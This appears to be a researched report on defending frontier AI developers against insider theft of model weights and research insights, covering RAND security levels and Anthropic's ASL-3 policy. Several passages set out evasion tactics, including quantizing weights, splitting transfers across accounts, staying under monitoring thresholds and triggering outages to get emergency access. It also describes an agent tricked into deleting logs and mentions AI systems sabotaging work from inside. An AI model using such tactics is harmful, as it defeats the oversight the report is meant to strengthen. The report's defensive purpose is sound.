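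Disk encryption does not protect the weights during training, because the chips have to decrypt them to use them. Someone who controls the operating system could then read them from memory. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. The processor sets aside an area of memory, sometimes called a secure enclave, that the operating system and the cloud provider's staff cannot read. Some recent AI chips extend this protection to GPU memory. The signed record covers the software inside the protected area, and the key server encrypts its reply so that only this software can open it. The NSA and its partners recommend secure enclaves for processing AI data.

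This step protects the weights from an infrastructure engineer who reads other people's memory and a technician who steals a disk, but not from the approved program. If the reviewed training code contains a command that saves an unencrypted copy, the hardware will run it. Someone who maintains the list of approved software could also add a malicious program to it. Researchers with physical access to machines have extracted secrets from protected processors, so the data centre still needs locks and cameras.

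### A checkpoint with a history

Every few hours, the job saves a checkpoint. A signing service calculates the file's hash and signs it. This step, called model signing, lets anyone with the matching public key confirm that the file has not changed since. A provenance attestation states which code, dataset, starting model and machine produced the checkpoint. The pipeline should hold the signing key, because a researcher who held it could train a model elsewhere and sign it as the company's own.

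Banerjee and Aarne are concerned about a "model swap", in which someone trains a poisoned model separately and puts it in place of the real one. A server that checks the signature before loading a model will reject the substitute. They also want servers to recheck the weights periodically while the model is in use. At least two people should approve each new deployment, and someone independent should confirm that the deployed model matches the approved checkpoint.

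The server has to check the signature before it opens the file, because some formats can carry malware. Many AI developers store models in Python's Pickle format, which can run code as soon as someone loads the file. Smith and Ingram report that in early 2024 researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models.

The weights change at every step of training, so there is no fixed hash to check them against. If an insider altered them in memory between two checkpoints, the second checkpoint would include the change and still have a valid signature. Repeating that stretch of training might reveal the change.

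### The audit entry

By the end of the job, the audit log should contain the researcher's request, the approver's name, the program's provenance, the dataset's hash, the release of the key and the signature on each checkpoint. Google keeps the source code of programs that pass through BAB for at least 18 months, including code that its author never added to the main repository, so investigators can read what ran.

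The entries are most useful when software compares them. If the key server released a key without a matching request, or a checkpoint exists that no recorded job produced, someone has probably bypassed a control. An investigator can notice this without suspecting anyone in particular.

BAB rechecks running jobs at least once a day, in case their policies have changed. When it finds a job that breaks the rules, it notifies the service's owners. That works well for mistakes, but an insider may be one of those owners. A company worried about insiders should also send these alerts to a separate security team, as Google does when someone uses BAB's emergency override.

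### Separate identities for AI agents

An AI agent might submit the training job on the researcher's behalf. If it uses the researcher's login, no one can tell from the log which of them did what. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with agencies from the US, UK, Canada and New Zealand, recommends giving each agent its own cryptographic identity and refusing any agent not listed in a central register. Agents should receive just-in-time credentials for powerful actions and prove their identity before each one. LiteLLM's agents had instead used a token belonging to the owner of its GitHub organization.

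Giving an agent a separate identity does not prevent the "confused deputy" problem, in which someone with few permissions persuades an agent with many to act for them. In the guidance's example, an insider outside the IT team asks an agent to install a security update and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent has permission to do both, so it deletes the evidence. A company can avoid this by limiting the agent to actions that both it and the person instructing it are permitted to take. An agent working for someone without access to the weights would then have no access to them either.

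The guidance also says agents should be unable to write to logs, and that a person should approve any request to delete log entries or send data out of the network. NIST adds that companies might let a software agent log in with a simple key when an employee in the same role would need a password and a second factor. An attacker will try the agent first because its login is easier to compromise.

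### When two people have to agree

Two-party authorization appears at several of these steps. Its value depends on how many people could take part in a theft and how their choices are related. Suppose each of *n* people would collude with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that nobody would is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the chance that exactly one would is *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹. Subtracting both from 1 gives the chance that at least two would. With *p* at 2%, as in Nevo's illustration, the results are:

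| People with access | At least one would collude | At least two would collude |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 64% | 26% |
| 5 | 9.6% | 0.4% |

Cutting the group to five therefore reduces the risk more than requiring a second approver in the group of 50. Doing both lowers it to 0.4%.

The 0.4% is almost certainly too low, because colleagues' choices are not independent. They may share a bad manager or a political cause, and a recruiter who wins over one of them will ask for introductions to the rest. Suppose that such shared influences raise each person's probability of colluding to 21% in one team out of 20, while it is 1% in the other 19, so the average is still 2%. The chance that a team of five contains at least two colluders then rises to 1.5%, about four times the figure in the table. The chance of at least one falls slightly, to 8%, because the colluders are concentrated in fewer teams.

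The calculation also leaves out approvers who are deceived and thieves who control two accounts, as LiteLLM's attacker did.

A company can make collusion harder by choosing the approver itself. If exactly two of the 50 people would collude and requesters can choose their approvers, one of the two can ask the other to approve the theft. If software picks at random from the other 49, it will pick the accomplice only about 2% of the time. But a randomly chosen colleague may know too little about the project to recognise a strange request.

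Approving requests out of habit is probably a bigger problem than collusion. An approver who handles 40 requests a day will see 10,000 in a working year, and perhaps none of them will be a theft, so approving without reading saves time and almost never causes trouble. Google addresses this mainly by reducing the number of requests. Software handles routine maintenance, and staff so rarely need direct access to the most critical services that a security team examines every case. A company can also show approvers the exact command, the amount of data and its destination, and occasionally send a fake request that they should refuse.

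### How long it takes to copy the weights

An egress limit gives a company time to notice a theft. One terabyte of weights is 8 trillion bits, which takes 800,000 seconds, or about nine days, to transfer out at 10 megabits a second, and 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit a second. If the security team reviews outgoing transfers every morning, it has about nine chances to stop the copying at the slower rate, but a thief could finish overnight at the faster one.

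A 3,000-character page of notes takes about two milliseconds to send even at the slower rate. Any egress limit that lets people work would also let that page through, so these limits do almost nothing to protect algorithmic insights.

The thief can also shorten the nine days. Storing each of the model's numbers in four bits instead of 16 makes the model a little worse but cuts its size to a quarter, so copying it takes just over two days. If the limit applies to each account separately, ten accounts could move the full terabyte in 22 hours. The company therefore has to limit the total data that leaves the protected system across all accounts. It also has to search people for disks, because data carried out on a disk does not pass through the network.

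A slow connection can be enough for a model that answers questions in text. Each reader needs perhaps 30 tokens a second, at about four bytes each, so 10 megabits a second could carry roughly 10,000 conversations at once. Pictures and video need far more bandwidth. The company also has to move whole models when it opens a new data centre, and it will not want to wait nine days each time. It could keep one fast connection for these transfers that carries only encrypted weights to a fixed destination and opens only after two people approve.

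### Alarms about unusual behaviour

Zero-trust systems can compare each request with a person's past behaviour, and NIST thinks this is more likely to catch an insider than older designs that only guard the edge of the network. But honest staff often do unusual things too, such as changing projects, working late before a deadline or downloading many files to prepare a talk.

Suppose software scores the behaviour of 2,000 employees on each of 250 working days, producing 500,000 scores a year. It wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent days, which produces about 500 false alarms. One employee copies secret files on ten days, and the software flags eight of them. Only eight of the 508 alarms, or 1.6%, are real. If the software wrongly flagged 1% of innocent days, there would be about 5,000 false alarms, and the share of alarms that were real would fall to 0.16%.

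This software would be useful even with 500 false alarms, because an analyst could check two alarms a day and the thief would set off eight in a year. But an analyst who has closed 60 false alarms in a row may well close the next one after a polite explanation, especially from a respected engineer.

Restricting access makes the alarms more reliable, even though the software's accuracy doesn't change. If the software monitors only the 50 people who can open the weights, it produces 12,500 scores a year and 12 or 13 false alarms. If one of the 50 is the thief, about 39% of the alarms are real, so analysts have good reason to take each one seriously.

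An insider who learns how the monitoring software works can evade it by copying only a few files a day, or by starting early so that the copying is classed as normal. Google records the commands that staff run on its machines, but it describes detection as "inherently reactive and vulnerable to evasion and obfuscation". This is partly why it removed most people's access to the command line instead of relying on monitoring.

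### Administrators and emergency access

Whoever writes the policy engine's rules can also change them. NIST advises logging and auditing every change, but an audit may come weeks after an administrator has given a friend access to the weights for an afternoon. Google treats changes to BAB policies as code changes, so another engineer has to approve them first. A company should also limit who can read the rules. NIST points out that they show which accounts have access to the most valuable data, and someone recruiting insiders could use them to decide whom to approach.

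If the engine goes offline, nobody can get permission to do anything, including repair it. Companies therefore keep an emergency route, sometimes called "breakglass" access after the glass over a fire alarm. At Google, a developer can override BAB during an outage to run code that nobody has reviewed. The developer has to give a reason, and the system saves a copy of the code and alerts the central security team and the service's owners.

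For its most critical services, Google requires a second person's approval even in an emergency. The only exception is when a failure has locked everyone out. Google keeps the keys for that case offline in tamper-resistant hardware, and the system records everything the person using them types.

An insider could cause an outage to get emergency access, especially at night, when the approver is tired and wants the service back. The access would still trigger an alert, but copying a model over a fast connection takes only hours, so the response may come too late. A company can reduce this risk by deciding in advance to exclude the keys that decrypt the weights from the emergency role. Engineers may need to restart machines, undo a recent change or run untested code to end an outage, but they rarely need to download the model.

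### The cost to research speed

If these checks take 20 minutes a day from each of 200 researchers, the company loses about 67 hours of work a day, the equivalent of eight full-time people. At $500,000 a year each, that is about $4 million a year, which is small compared with the cost of training a large model. The checks may do more harm by discouraging researchers from trying experiments that require permission, but this is hard to measure.

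Google acknowledges that BAB can slow down new systems and experiments. Sandboxing untrusted programs also uses more computing power and can cut efficiency by 10% or more. On a cluster of 10,000 GPUs, a 10% loss would be like switching off 1,000 of them. Banerjee and Aarne think such friction stops companies from adopting many of the measures they recommend, and they call for research into versions that are easier for developers to use.

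BeyondCorp also caused more ordinary problems. A typing error in the device inventory could lock an employee out, and as Google added exceptions, it became harder to explain why the system had denied someone access. Osborn and colleagues describe a tool Google built to trace the reasons and suggest a fix. Google also gave each exception an owner and an expiry date, so that a temporary exception for one team would not become a permanent security gap.

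Before enforcing its proposed rules, Google simulated them on records of real network traffic to see which work they would interrupt. An AI developer could likewise test its rules on records of a month of training jobs before blocking any. Google's simulation also uncovered services that staff had supposedly shut down but that were still running, with no clear purpose.

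## RAND's security levels and what they ask against insiders

How much inconvenience a developer should accept from security controls depends on which attackers it expects. A check that stops an amateur may do nothing against an intelligence service that has recruited an insider. RAND researchers have tried to match defences to attackers, first for model weights in 2024 and then for algorithmic insights in July 2026. In both schemes, a company can meet the first two security levels without a serious defence against its own staff.

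### Five classes of attacker

For *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff from frontier AI companies and two specialists in insider threats. The researchers listed 38 ways to steal a model, in nine categories ranging from software flaws to armed break-ins. They included a method if they found a real case of it, if most of the experts who commented thought it likely to emerge, or if several experts vouched for non-public cases.

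Before compiling this list, they had sorted attackers into five classes of operational capacity (OC), according to the resources behind a single operation.

| Class | Typical attacker | People | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur | 1 | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
| OC2 | Professional hacker looking for easy targets | 1 | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| OC3 | Crime syndicate, or an insider | 10 | Several months | Up to $1 million |
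| OC4 | Leading state, standard operation | 100 | A year | Up to $10 million |
| OC5 | Leading state, top-priority operation | 1,000 | Years | Up to $1 billion |

Each class of attacker can do everything the classes below it can. A security level (SL) has the same number as the class it should stop, so an SL3 system can "likely thwart" OC3 attackers. The claim for SL5 is weaker, since one could "plausibly" say that an SL5 system stops most OC5 operations.

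RAND's benchmark for each level lists the minimum measures a company would probably need. Every benchmark includes zero trust, and the required standard rises through the four stages of a CISA maturity model, from "Traditional" at SL1 to "Optimal" at SL4. SL5 keeps all the earlier controls and adds others, including several that still needed development, because RAND thought existing products and standard practice could not defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state.

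### Why an ordinary insider counts as OC3

RAND puts a disgruntled researcher in the same class as crime syndicates because defending against either takes a similar investment. The researcher doesn't have a team of ten, a million dollars or much hacking skill, but makes up for this by already having access.

The SL3 benchmark includes measures against both threats, because the measures each requires only partly overlap. Against insiders, the company limits the number of people with access to the weights and requires a second person to approve sensitive actions. Staff use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult, for example by letting them send the model prompts but not open the file. The company also runs an insider threat programme and hires outside testers to act as disloyal employees.

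The SL2 benchmark does not cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks at that level. A company with strong passwords, prompt software updates and encrypted disks could therefore claim SL2 and still have no plan for an employee who steals from it. A company that could stop a ransomware gang but not theft by its own engineers would fall short of SL3, however much it had spent on security.

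An insider's class also depends on who is backing them. Linwei Ding, who seems to have acted for himself and his start-up, fits OC3. If a foreign intelligence service had trained him and told him which files to take, the operation would have belonged in OC4 or OC5. In either case, Google would have seen the same engineer opening the same documents. An employer cannot easily tell which level of defence it needs, because it usually cannot see who recruited the insider.

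### The estimated odds of bribery, extortion and placement

The experts also helped RAND estimate, on a scale from 1 to 5, how feasible each method is for each class of attacker. A score of 1 means a single operation against a single target has up to a 20% chance of success. Each further point adds 20 percentage points, so a 5 means more than 80% (see table).

| Attacker | Social engineering | Bribery or extortion | Planted applicant |
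|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | 40–60% | Up to 20% | Up to 20% |
| OC2 | 60–80% | Up to 20% | Up to 20% |
| OC3 | Over 80% | 60–80% | Up to 20% |
| OC4 | Over 80% | 60–80% | 40–60% |
| OC5 | Over 80% | Over 80% | Over 80% |

Bribery is unlikely to succeed for an OC2 attacker with a budget of $10,000, but likely to succeed for an OC3 attacker with $1 million. Deception takes much less money, and even an amateur has roughly a 50 percent chance of succeeding at it.

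These odds assume that the victim is an average technology company with only SL1 security, and they count an attack as a success if it brings the thief closer to the weights, even if several steps remain. The OC3 score also reflects whichever member of that mixed class is best at the method. The 60–80% figure is therefore not the chance that a gang with a million dollars could buy a model.

A score of 1 can also be misleading. RAND generally assigned a defence to the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 for the matching method, which would put defences against planted staff at SL4. But a method with a 15% chance of success also scores 1, and ten independent attempts at 15% would succeed at least once about 80% of the time. North Korea's remote workers got hired by applying for many jobs under borrowed names. RAND was considering a more expensive method, in which a spy service prepares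 its own agent for a sensitive job. The cheaper method still gets someone hired, though that person may not reach the weights.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mostly had to look outside AI for real cases. They illustrate bribery with Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who sold secrets to Moscow, and with US Navy sailors arrested in 2023 for passing information to China. One of the sailors admitted taking less than $15,000, far below the OC3 limit. The researchers describe extortion as ranging from simple pressure to threats against a target's family.

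Seduction has no score of its own in the 2024 table. The 2026 paper lists it separately and says that foreign services have sought long romantic relationships to get information, but its only source is a 2010 magazine history of "honey traps". That is good evidence that spies use the method, but not of how often it works on engineers. On candidate placement, the paper notes that a service working at scale can use agents it trained before it chose the target. A company founded last year could therefore attract an applicant with a genuine ten-year career who has been an agent throughout.

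### The workshop on algorithmic insights

The 2026 study lists 44 methods in the same nine categories. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count six as new. Two involve people disclosing information, either as former employees or as targets of elicitation. Three involve watching or listening from outside a building, through a device hidden inside it, or over someone's shoulder. The sixth uses poisoned data to make a model leak secrets. The other 38 differ slightly from the 2024 list. For example, password cracking has been removed, and seduction and front companies now have separate entries.

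Watching and listening matter more here because a thief can steal an insight by overhearing or reading it, but can't steal a model's weights that way. The team cites a 2016 experiment at 46 companies in eight countries, in which testers tried to collect sensitive information just by looking. They succeeded in 91% of attempts, and about half of the attempts took less than 15 minutes. 3M, which sponsored the experiment, sells privacy screens, and the companies were not AI developers, but the result suggests that ordinary offices offer little protection.

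RAND held its two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. Ten experts attended and ten others contributed separately. They judged which attackers could use each method and how well the proposed defences would work. The researchers compared the two judgements to find where a level was too weak or too strong, and interviewed eight experts to understand their reasoning.

The experts named human intelligence as their greatest concern and rated human and procedural failures as highly feasible to exploit at every level, including OC1. In 2024, bribery and extortion had scored only 1 for OC1 and OC2. The change is more likely due to the difference between stealing insights and stealing weights than to amateurs becoming better at bribery. A talkative former employee may give away an insight for free, but not a terabyte of weights. The two studies also used different scoring methods, which could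 explain part of the change.

The new scores are hard to interpret because Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe the ratings behind them in two ways. In one chapter, experts gave yes-or-no ratings, which the researchers combined and converted to a five-point scale. In another, the ratings ran from 1 to 5. If the answers were yes or no, a high score may show only that the experts agreed. Twenty people who each thought an attack had a 55% chance of working might all answer yes and produce a 5, while the 2024 scale would give that attack a 3. The individual scores would help settle this, but the appendix that is supposed to contain them covers compartmentalization instead.

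The panel also had only 20 members, three of whom specialized in human intelligence and one in AI research. If 14 of them said a method was feasible, the true share among all such experts could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 86%, even if RAND had chosen the panel at random, which it did not. The panel's shared concern about human intelligence is more convincing than any single score because most of its members specialized in other kinds of security.

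### Need-to-know and offboarding at ISL2

Insight security levels (ISLs) supplement the security levels for weights, and a company can choose a different level for each. It might protect its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2 if it thinks thieves mainly want the weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues don't assign particular controls to particular kinds of insight, because one insight may exist as code, as a document and in several people's memories.

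They explain compartmentalization with the example of an imaginary company that has found a recipe for training models with much less computing power. Dr. Chen, who works on another team, selects the training data and needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on that data. With no controls, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a Slack channel that dozens of people can read, and Dr. Chen saves it on her laptop. At ISL1, the company encrypts and logs its messages, and staff sign agreements not to disclose insights. But every employee can still open the recipe, so an attacker needs only one employee's login.

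At ISL2, managers share sensitive research only with those who need it. Dr. Chen asks her manager, who asks the head of the recipe team, who sends a summary without the recipe. Someone who takes over her account now finds only the summary. This control relies on the managers' judgement, and a busy team leader may forward the full document to avoid writing a summary.

Under ISL2, the company also closes a leaver's accounts, collects their devices, reminds them of their duty of confidentiality and asks them to confirm that they have returned or deleted any data in personal accounts. This confirmation depends on the leaver's honesty, as the false statement Ding signed for Google showed, and a researcher who deletes everything still remembers what they learned. ISL2 also has the company train all staff to recognise attempts to get secrets from them and protect those who report concerns.

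RAND thinks the benefits of these measures far outweigh their drawbacks. The main drawback in daily work is delay. A question that once took a minute to answer on Slack may take a day and involve two managers, but most employees keep their usual tools and habits.

### Screening and monitoring at ISL3

ISL3 formalizes the managers' habit. The recipe team becomes a compartment with a codeword, such as ALPINE, and Dr. Chen's team becomes SUMMIT. Each compartment has its own list of authorized people, its own confidentiality agreement and software that enforces the list. An ALPINE researcher writes Dr. Chen a summary that leaves out the techniques and sends it through a logged channel. The system alerts the security staff because this is the first transfer between the two teams. An insider who tried to collect secrets from many compartments would leave a series of such transfer requests.

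The company screens applicants for sensitive roles. After hiring, it uses behaviour analytics software to flag unusual activity, and security staff randomly check desks and devices. Administrators get elevated access only when a task requires it (just-in-time access), and it expires after each task.

Throughout the day, researchers can't work on insights from their own phones or laptops, use USB drives or leave notes on their desks. Software restricts screenshots, printing and copying text into programs the company does not manage. The copying restriction might have stopped Ding from pasting Google's documents into a notes application. It would also annoy an honest engineer who wanted to paste an error message into an outside website.

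Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect staff to notice these limits, but point out that defence contractors already work under similar ones. AI researchers, however, may be able to move to a rival with looser rules.

### Two-person access and private life at ISL4

At ISL4, the company prepares for the standard operations of intelligence services. Nobody can open the most sensitive insights alone, so two ALPINE members have to approve Dr. Chen's request. Her summary carries a hidden mark that would identify her copy if it leaked. When she writes a document that draws on the summary, the operating system tags the new file and blocks her from saving it in an unauthorized location. Each compartment has separate encryption keys, so an attacker who controlled every SUMMIT server still could not read ALPINE's files.

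Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also suggest "canary traps", in which the company gives people slightly different versions of a document, such as a training recipe with one setting changed, and watches for a version to appear elsewhere. This can expose a leaker whom the logs missed. But an engineer may use the false setting in a real training run unless someone keeps careful track of the versions.

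The rules now also cover staff's private lives. Staff need approval before they travel abroad, especially to countries where a foreign intelligence service might approach them. Those with access to the most sensitive insights must report relationships that could lead to a conflict of interest or coercion. The security team looks for unusual combinations of travel, meetings, building entries and messages. It also reviews papers and social media posts that might reveal an insight.

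People in powerful roles have to take holidays and rotate their duties. A thief who must be at work every day to hide the theft will have trouble when a colleague takes over for two weeks. The company has to pay for training a second person for each job as well as for the holiday.

Ordinary office work slows down. Staff leave their phones outside secure areas, which have no Wi-Fi, and can work remotely only from approved locations. They can't use outside cloud services that help write code. A researcher whose parents live in a high-risk country has to ask permission to see them. Guards may search people as they leave. If 300 people leave twice a day and each search takes five minutes, the company loses 50 hours of work a day, not counting time spent queuing.

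### Cleared staff and onsite living at ISL5

ISL5 is for insights that the most capable states would make a top priority. The company gives access only to people with a government security clearance or an equivalent check. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe limiting access to people cleared by one country, such as cleared US persons, with no routine sharing with foreign nationals. All work on these insights takes place on secured premises, and the company may ban some staff from travelling to certain places.

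It may also require people to live on or next to the site, which reduces their unsupervised contact with outsiders and makes them easier to protect. A recruiter could no longer meet a researcher by chance at a party, and would find it much harder to threaten them at home. But the researcher's partner might need a new job and their children a new school, and most of the researcher's friends would be colleagues.

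Dr. Chen no longer knows who works in ALPINE. She sends her question through administrators who are not cleared for the technical content. Two ALPINE researchers write the answer, a security officer reviews it, and two people carry it on a disk to an agreed handover point. The exchange could easily take a week. Nobody can belong to two of the most sensitive compartments at once, and someone who moves between them may face a cooling-off period.

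Such a company would have trouble hiring. The clearance rule would exclude many foreign researchers, and others would refuse to live under supervision. The company might protect its existing insights well but produce fewer new ones, particularly if the people it turned away joined a rival.

### Where compartments help and where they leak

Suppose a company has 200 researchers who can all read one another's work, so any of the 19,900 possible pairs can discuss anything. If the company divides them into ten equal compartments, one disloyal person can reach only about a tenth of the insights. But only 1,900 pairs can still talk freely, and the rest, more than 90%, need permission. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues concede that strict separation is particularly hard in AI, where researchers often have to combine ideas from several areas. A company would probably do better to put strict barriers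 around a few of its most valuable techniques and leave the rest more open.

Compartments also give little protection from the people inside them. Every control in the ALPINE example protects the recipe from Dr. Chen or from someone using her account. The researcher who writes her summary knows the whole recipe and could repeat it from memory, without opening a marked file. Executives are another gap because they need results from many compartments to decide which projects to fund.

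### Physical protection and untested benchmarks

The 2026 experts disagreed most clearly about physical security and about whether the stricter measures are worth the lost productivity. Some with a background in ordinary cybersecurity doubted that companies needed soundproof rooms or walls that block radio signals. Most of those from the intelligence world thought these were essential for defending against states. A 2004 case cited by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues supports their view. Australian agents posing as aid workers bugged East Timor's cabinet room during talks over oil. That target was a government, but the recorder found at OpenAI two months after the study came out suggests that AI companies need some physical protection too. It doesn't settle whether they need shielded rooms, since checking the back of a television for such devices is much cheaper.

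Opinions had varied even more widely in 2024. Some experts told RAND that the SL3 benchmark was enough to stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Some insisted that only a few dozen people should have access to the weights, and others considered this unnecessary or unworkable. The experts agreed much more about SL1 and SL2, which consist largely of familiar good practice.

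No developer appears to have published a test of a complete benchmark, so nobody can say from experience how much theft ISL3 prevents compared with ISL2. RAND offers the levels as a rough guide and does not rank the measures within them, so a company that can afford only half of ISL3 this year has to decide for itself whether to start with screening or monitoring.

Companies could collect some of this evidence themselves. The SL4 benchmark for weights includes staged attempts to steal them and occasional tests of employees' integrity. A test team could try to reach ALPINE's files from a SUMMIT account, or check whether former employees' logins still work. A fake bribe would show how many people report an offer, but staff who learned of the test might mistake a real offer for another test.

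### Proposals for reaching SL5

In 2024 RAND said achieving SL5 was "currently not possible". One difficulty is that a commercial model has to be available to customers over the internet, while SL5 calls for storing the weights on a completely isolated network. RAND made an exception for the copies that serve customers, but those copies also need protection.

RAND recommended developing a device similar to a hardware security module, the tamper-resistant box in which banks keep encryption keys. The box performs calculations with the keys but never releases them. A version for AI would hold the weights, accept prompts and return only the model's answers. An administrator could restart the device but could not copy the weights. The company would still have to trust whoever loads the weights and whoever writes the device's software.

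The SL5 benchmark also calls for supervised access for everyone, active protection of executives and others who handle sensitive material, and eight independent layers of security. If each layer had a 30% chance of failing, all eight would fail together about once in 15,000 attempts. But if an insider with administrator access could switch off five of the layers, the other three would fail together about once in 37 attempts. The layers therefore need different administrators as well as different technology.

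RAND expects companies to need help from the national security community. Secure buildings and staff clearances can take years, so Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise any company that might need ISL5 to begin planning now. An automatically generated summary of an Effective Altruism Forum post, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, also suggests a partnership between government and industry. Governments know far more than companies about vetting and counterintelligence, but spies have worked inside them too, including Hanssen, who worked in counterintelligence at the FBI.

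### Estimates of where developers stand

The available ratings are estimates, none from a published audit of a named developer. In mid-2024, many of the experts RAND interviewed believed that organizations had already adopted many of the measures, especially at the lower levels. The forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, put its fictional leading developer at SL2 in early 2026 and still working towards SL3. In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought that most frontier developers might already have the measures in the lower levels for insights, and that an ordinary company could probably reach ISL3.

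Public evidence suggests that a company can have some measures from a higher security level while falling short of a lower one. Some AI companies tell staff to wipe their whiteboards, and Google ran data loss prevention software, both ISL3 measures. But the OpenAI employees who complained about the shared code repository, and Ding's lawyers in the Google case, described much wider access than the need-to-know rule at ISL2 allows.

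Because the levels are cumulative, a company that fails the need-to-know rule has not reached ISL2, even if it runs advanced monitoring. Developers' own security standards use different names and exceptions, so their claims don't correspond directly to RAND's levels. An outsider checking a claim of SL3 would have to ask which insiders it covers and how many people can open the weights.

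## What developers promise and the law requires about insiders

Anthropic's main security standard, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), covers some insiders and leaves out others, including every employee who can get access to the systems that run the model weights. Anthropic has published definitions of both groups and has applied the standard since May 2025. European and American rules require developers to deal with insiders but let them choose most of the controls.

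### The controls Anthropic announced

Anthropic adopted ASL-3 protections on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It could not rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training make weapons of mass destruction, though it had not established that the model needed stronger protection. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* describes more than 100 security controls meant to prevent theft of the model's weights, mainly by "sophisticated non-state actors".

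Several of the controls restrict Anthropic's own staff. An employee who needs access to the weights has to log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission soon expires. Anthropic also put a limit on outbound data from the systems that hold the weights. It called the limit preliminary and experimental, and expects to lower it over time. To set the limit, the company had to work out how data leaves its systems, which helped it detect and respond to attacks.

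Company computers run only approved software. Some changes to sensitive code need extra reviewers, and programmers must sign their changes cryptographically. Claude, Anthropic's model, helps review routine changes. Security staff also set out honeypots, which are decoys that no honest employee has a reason to open. In plans it published in 2024 and described as non-binding, Anthropic mentioned using fake model weights as a decoy and regularly sweeping its premises for listening devices.

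When ASL-3 began, 5.2% of Anthropic's employees worked in security or related jobs, near the bottom of the 5–10% it had expected to need. The company was still reducing the number of exceptions and bypasses to its controls. Exceptions help insiders more than outsiders because engineers learn about them through ordinary work.

Outside companies that host Anthropic's models must have equivalent controls, including protections against their own insiders. The ASL-3 standard protects model weights, and the forum group that gained access to Claude Mythos Preview through a vendor is not known to have obtained them. ASL-3 also wouldn't cover a theft like Linwei Ding's, since he took design documents.

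### The insiders ASL-3 leaves out

The Anthropic policy behind ASL-3 divides insiders into two groups by their access to systems that process model weights. A "basic" insider has no access, permanent or temporary. A "sophisticated" insider has permanent access or can request temporary access. The terms don't refer to skill, so even a new engineer who can request an hour of access is a "sophisticated" insider.

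ASL-3 covers only basic insiders and excludes "state-compromised" ones, meaning people whom a government has recruited or forced to help. The company's list of possible attacks includes coercing employees, even though ASL-3 excludes the attackers most likely to have the resources to do it.

Anthropic's exclusion used to be narrower. In the March 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company promised to "mitigate most insider risk" and excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". It changed the wording on 14 May, eight days before it put ASL-3 into effect. The standard no longer covers an engineer with access who steals a model to sell to a criminal group.

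Anthropic gave its reasons in the policy's change log. The weapons risk that ASL-3 addresses depends on many people getting an unguarded model, which the company thought more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak (a technique that reliably gets past a model's safeguards) than through theft. It added that few employees would be able to steal a model. ASL-3 also applies to models that can automate junior research work, but for those the company worried about AI systems sabotaging its work from inside, which does not require stealing weights.

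The argument about jailbreaks is reasonable if jailbreaks are much more common than thefts. The argument about the number of employees is weaker because, even if few people could steal a model, one thief can publish it for everyone. On Nevo's illustrative figures, 50 people with access were enough to make a leak more likely than not.

Critics argue that the exclusion undoes the promise. The standard is supposed to make Anthropic "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", but it leaves out the people who could steal them most easily. The exclusion is also awkward in cases of bribery. The standard still covers corporate espionage teams, so if one bribed an engineer with access to the weights, the standard would cover the team but not the engineer.

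The policy also leaves open whether cloud companies' staff count as insiders. If they do, ASL-3 excludes many people whom Anthropic does not employ and cannot vet from the threats it covers. Otherwise, Anthropic has promised to withstand an espionage team working at the company that runs its machines.

In Anthropic's defence, it did not remove any controls when it changed the wording. Two-party approval applies to exactly the employees whom the standard excludes, and the company committed to improving these protections. So the exclusion limits what Anthropic claims to have achieved, and an accurate claim is more useful to outsiders than an inflated one. But a company that narrows a standard just before having to meet it will have trouble convincing outsiders that low risk was the only reason.

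Anthropic's explanation has also changed. In 2025 it argued that the risks did not warrant protection against these insiders. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) quotes a February 2026 risk report in which Anthropic wrote that defending against them "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". Both statements may be true, but the second gives customers and governments more reason to worry because it suggests that the company cannot yet defend against these insiders.

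ASL-3 is easy to confuse with RAND's SL3, which does include measures against a disgruntled employee with access. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, puts the security of frontier AI companies at roughly SL3. By Anthropic's own account, its protections against insiders fell short of that level, at least in February.

### The current policy and the delayed training run

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in February 2026 and has revised it several times since. The newest version found for this report took effect on 8 July. The company still promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. It now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone.

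Anthropic plans an "eyes on everything" system that would keep central logs of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for security threats and "concerning behavior by insiders (humans as well as AI systems themselves)". Unlike ASL-3, this plan makes no exception for people with access to the weights. It is one of the measures for AI that can replace or dramatically speed up large research teams. The detailed goals appear in a separate roadmap, and Anthropic describes them as public goals on which it will grade itself, "not hard commitments".

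Anthropic's recommendations for the industry go much further than ASL-3, since they cover staff who misuse or secretly modify a model as well as those who steal one. At the same level of capability, a developer should be able to argue convincingly that "even malicious employees" with the highest level of access could not use its systems to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic thinks this would probably require controls on everyone, including the chief executive. A company would then need administrators who can refuse the chief executive, and a board that supports them when they do. Anthropic also recommends security against theft at about RAND's SL4.

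Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), then announced a delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. According to a passage reproduced by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, the company put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. The main purpose of the delay was to improve the security of the new model's weights and the quality of its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended. Amodei said no incident or credible suspicion of one had prompted the decision.

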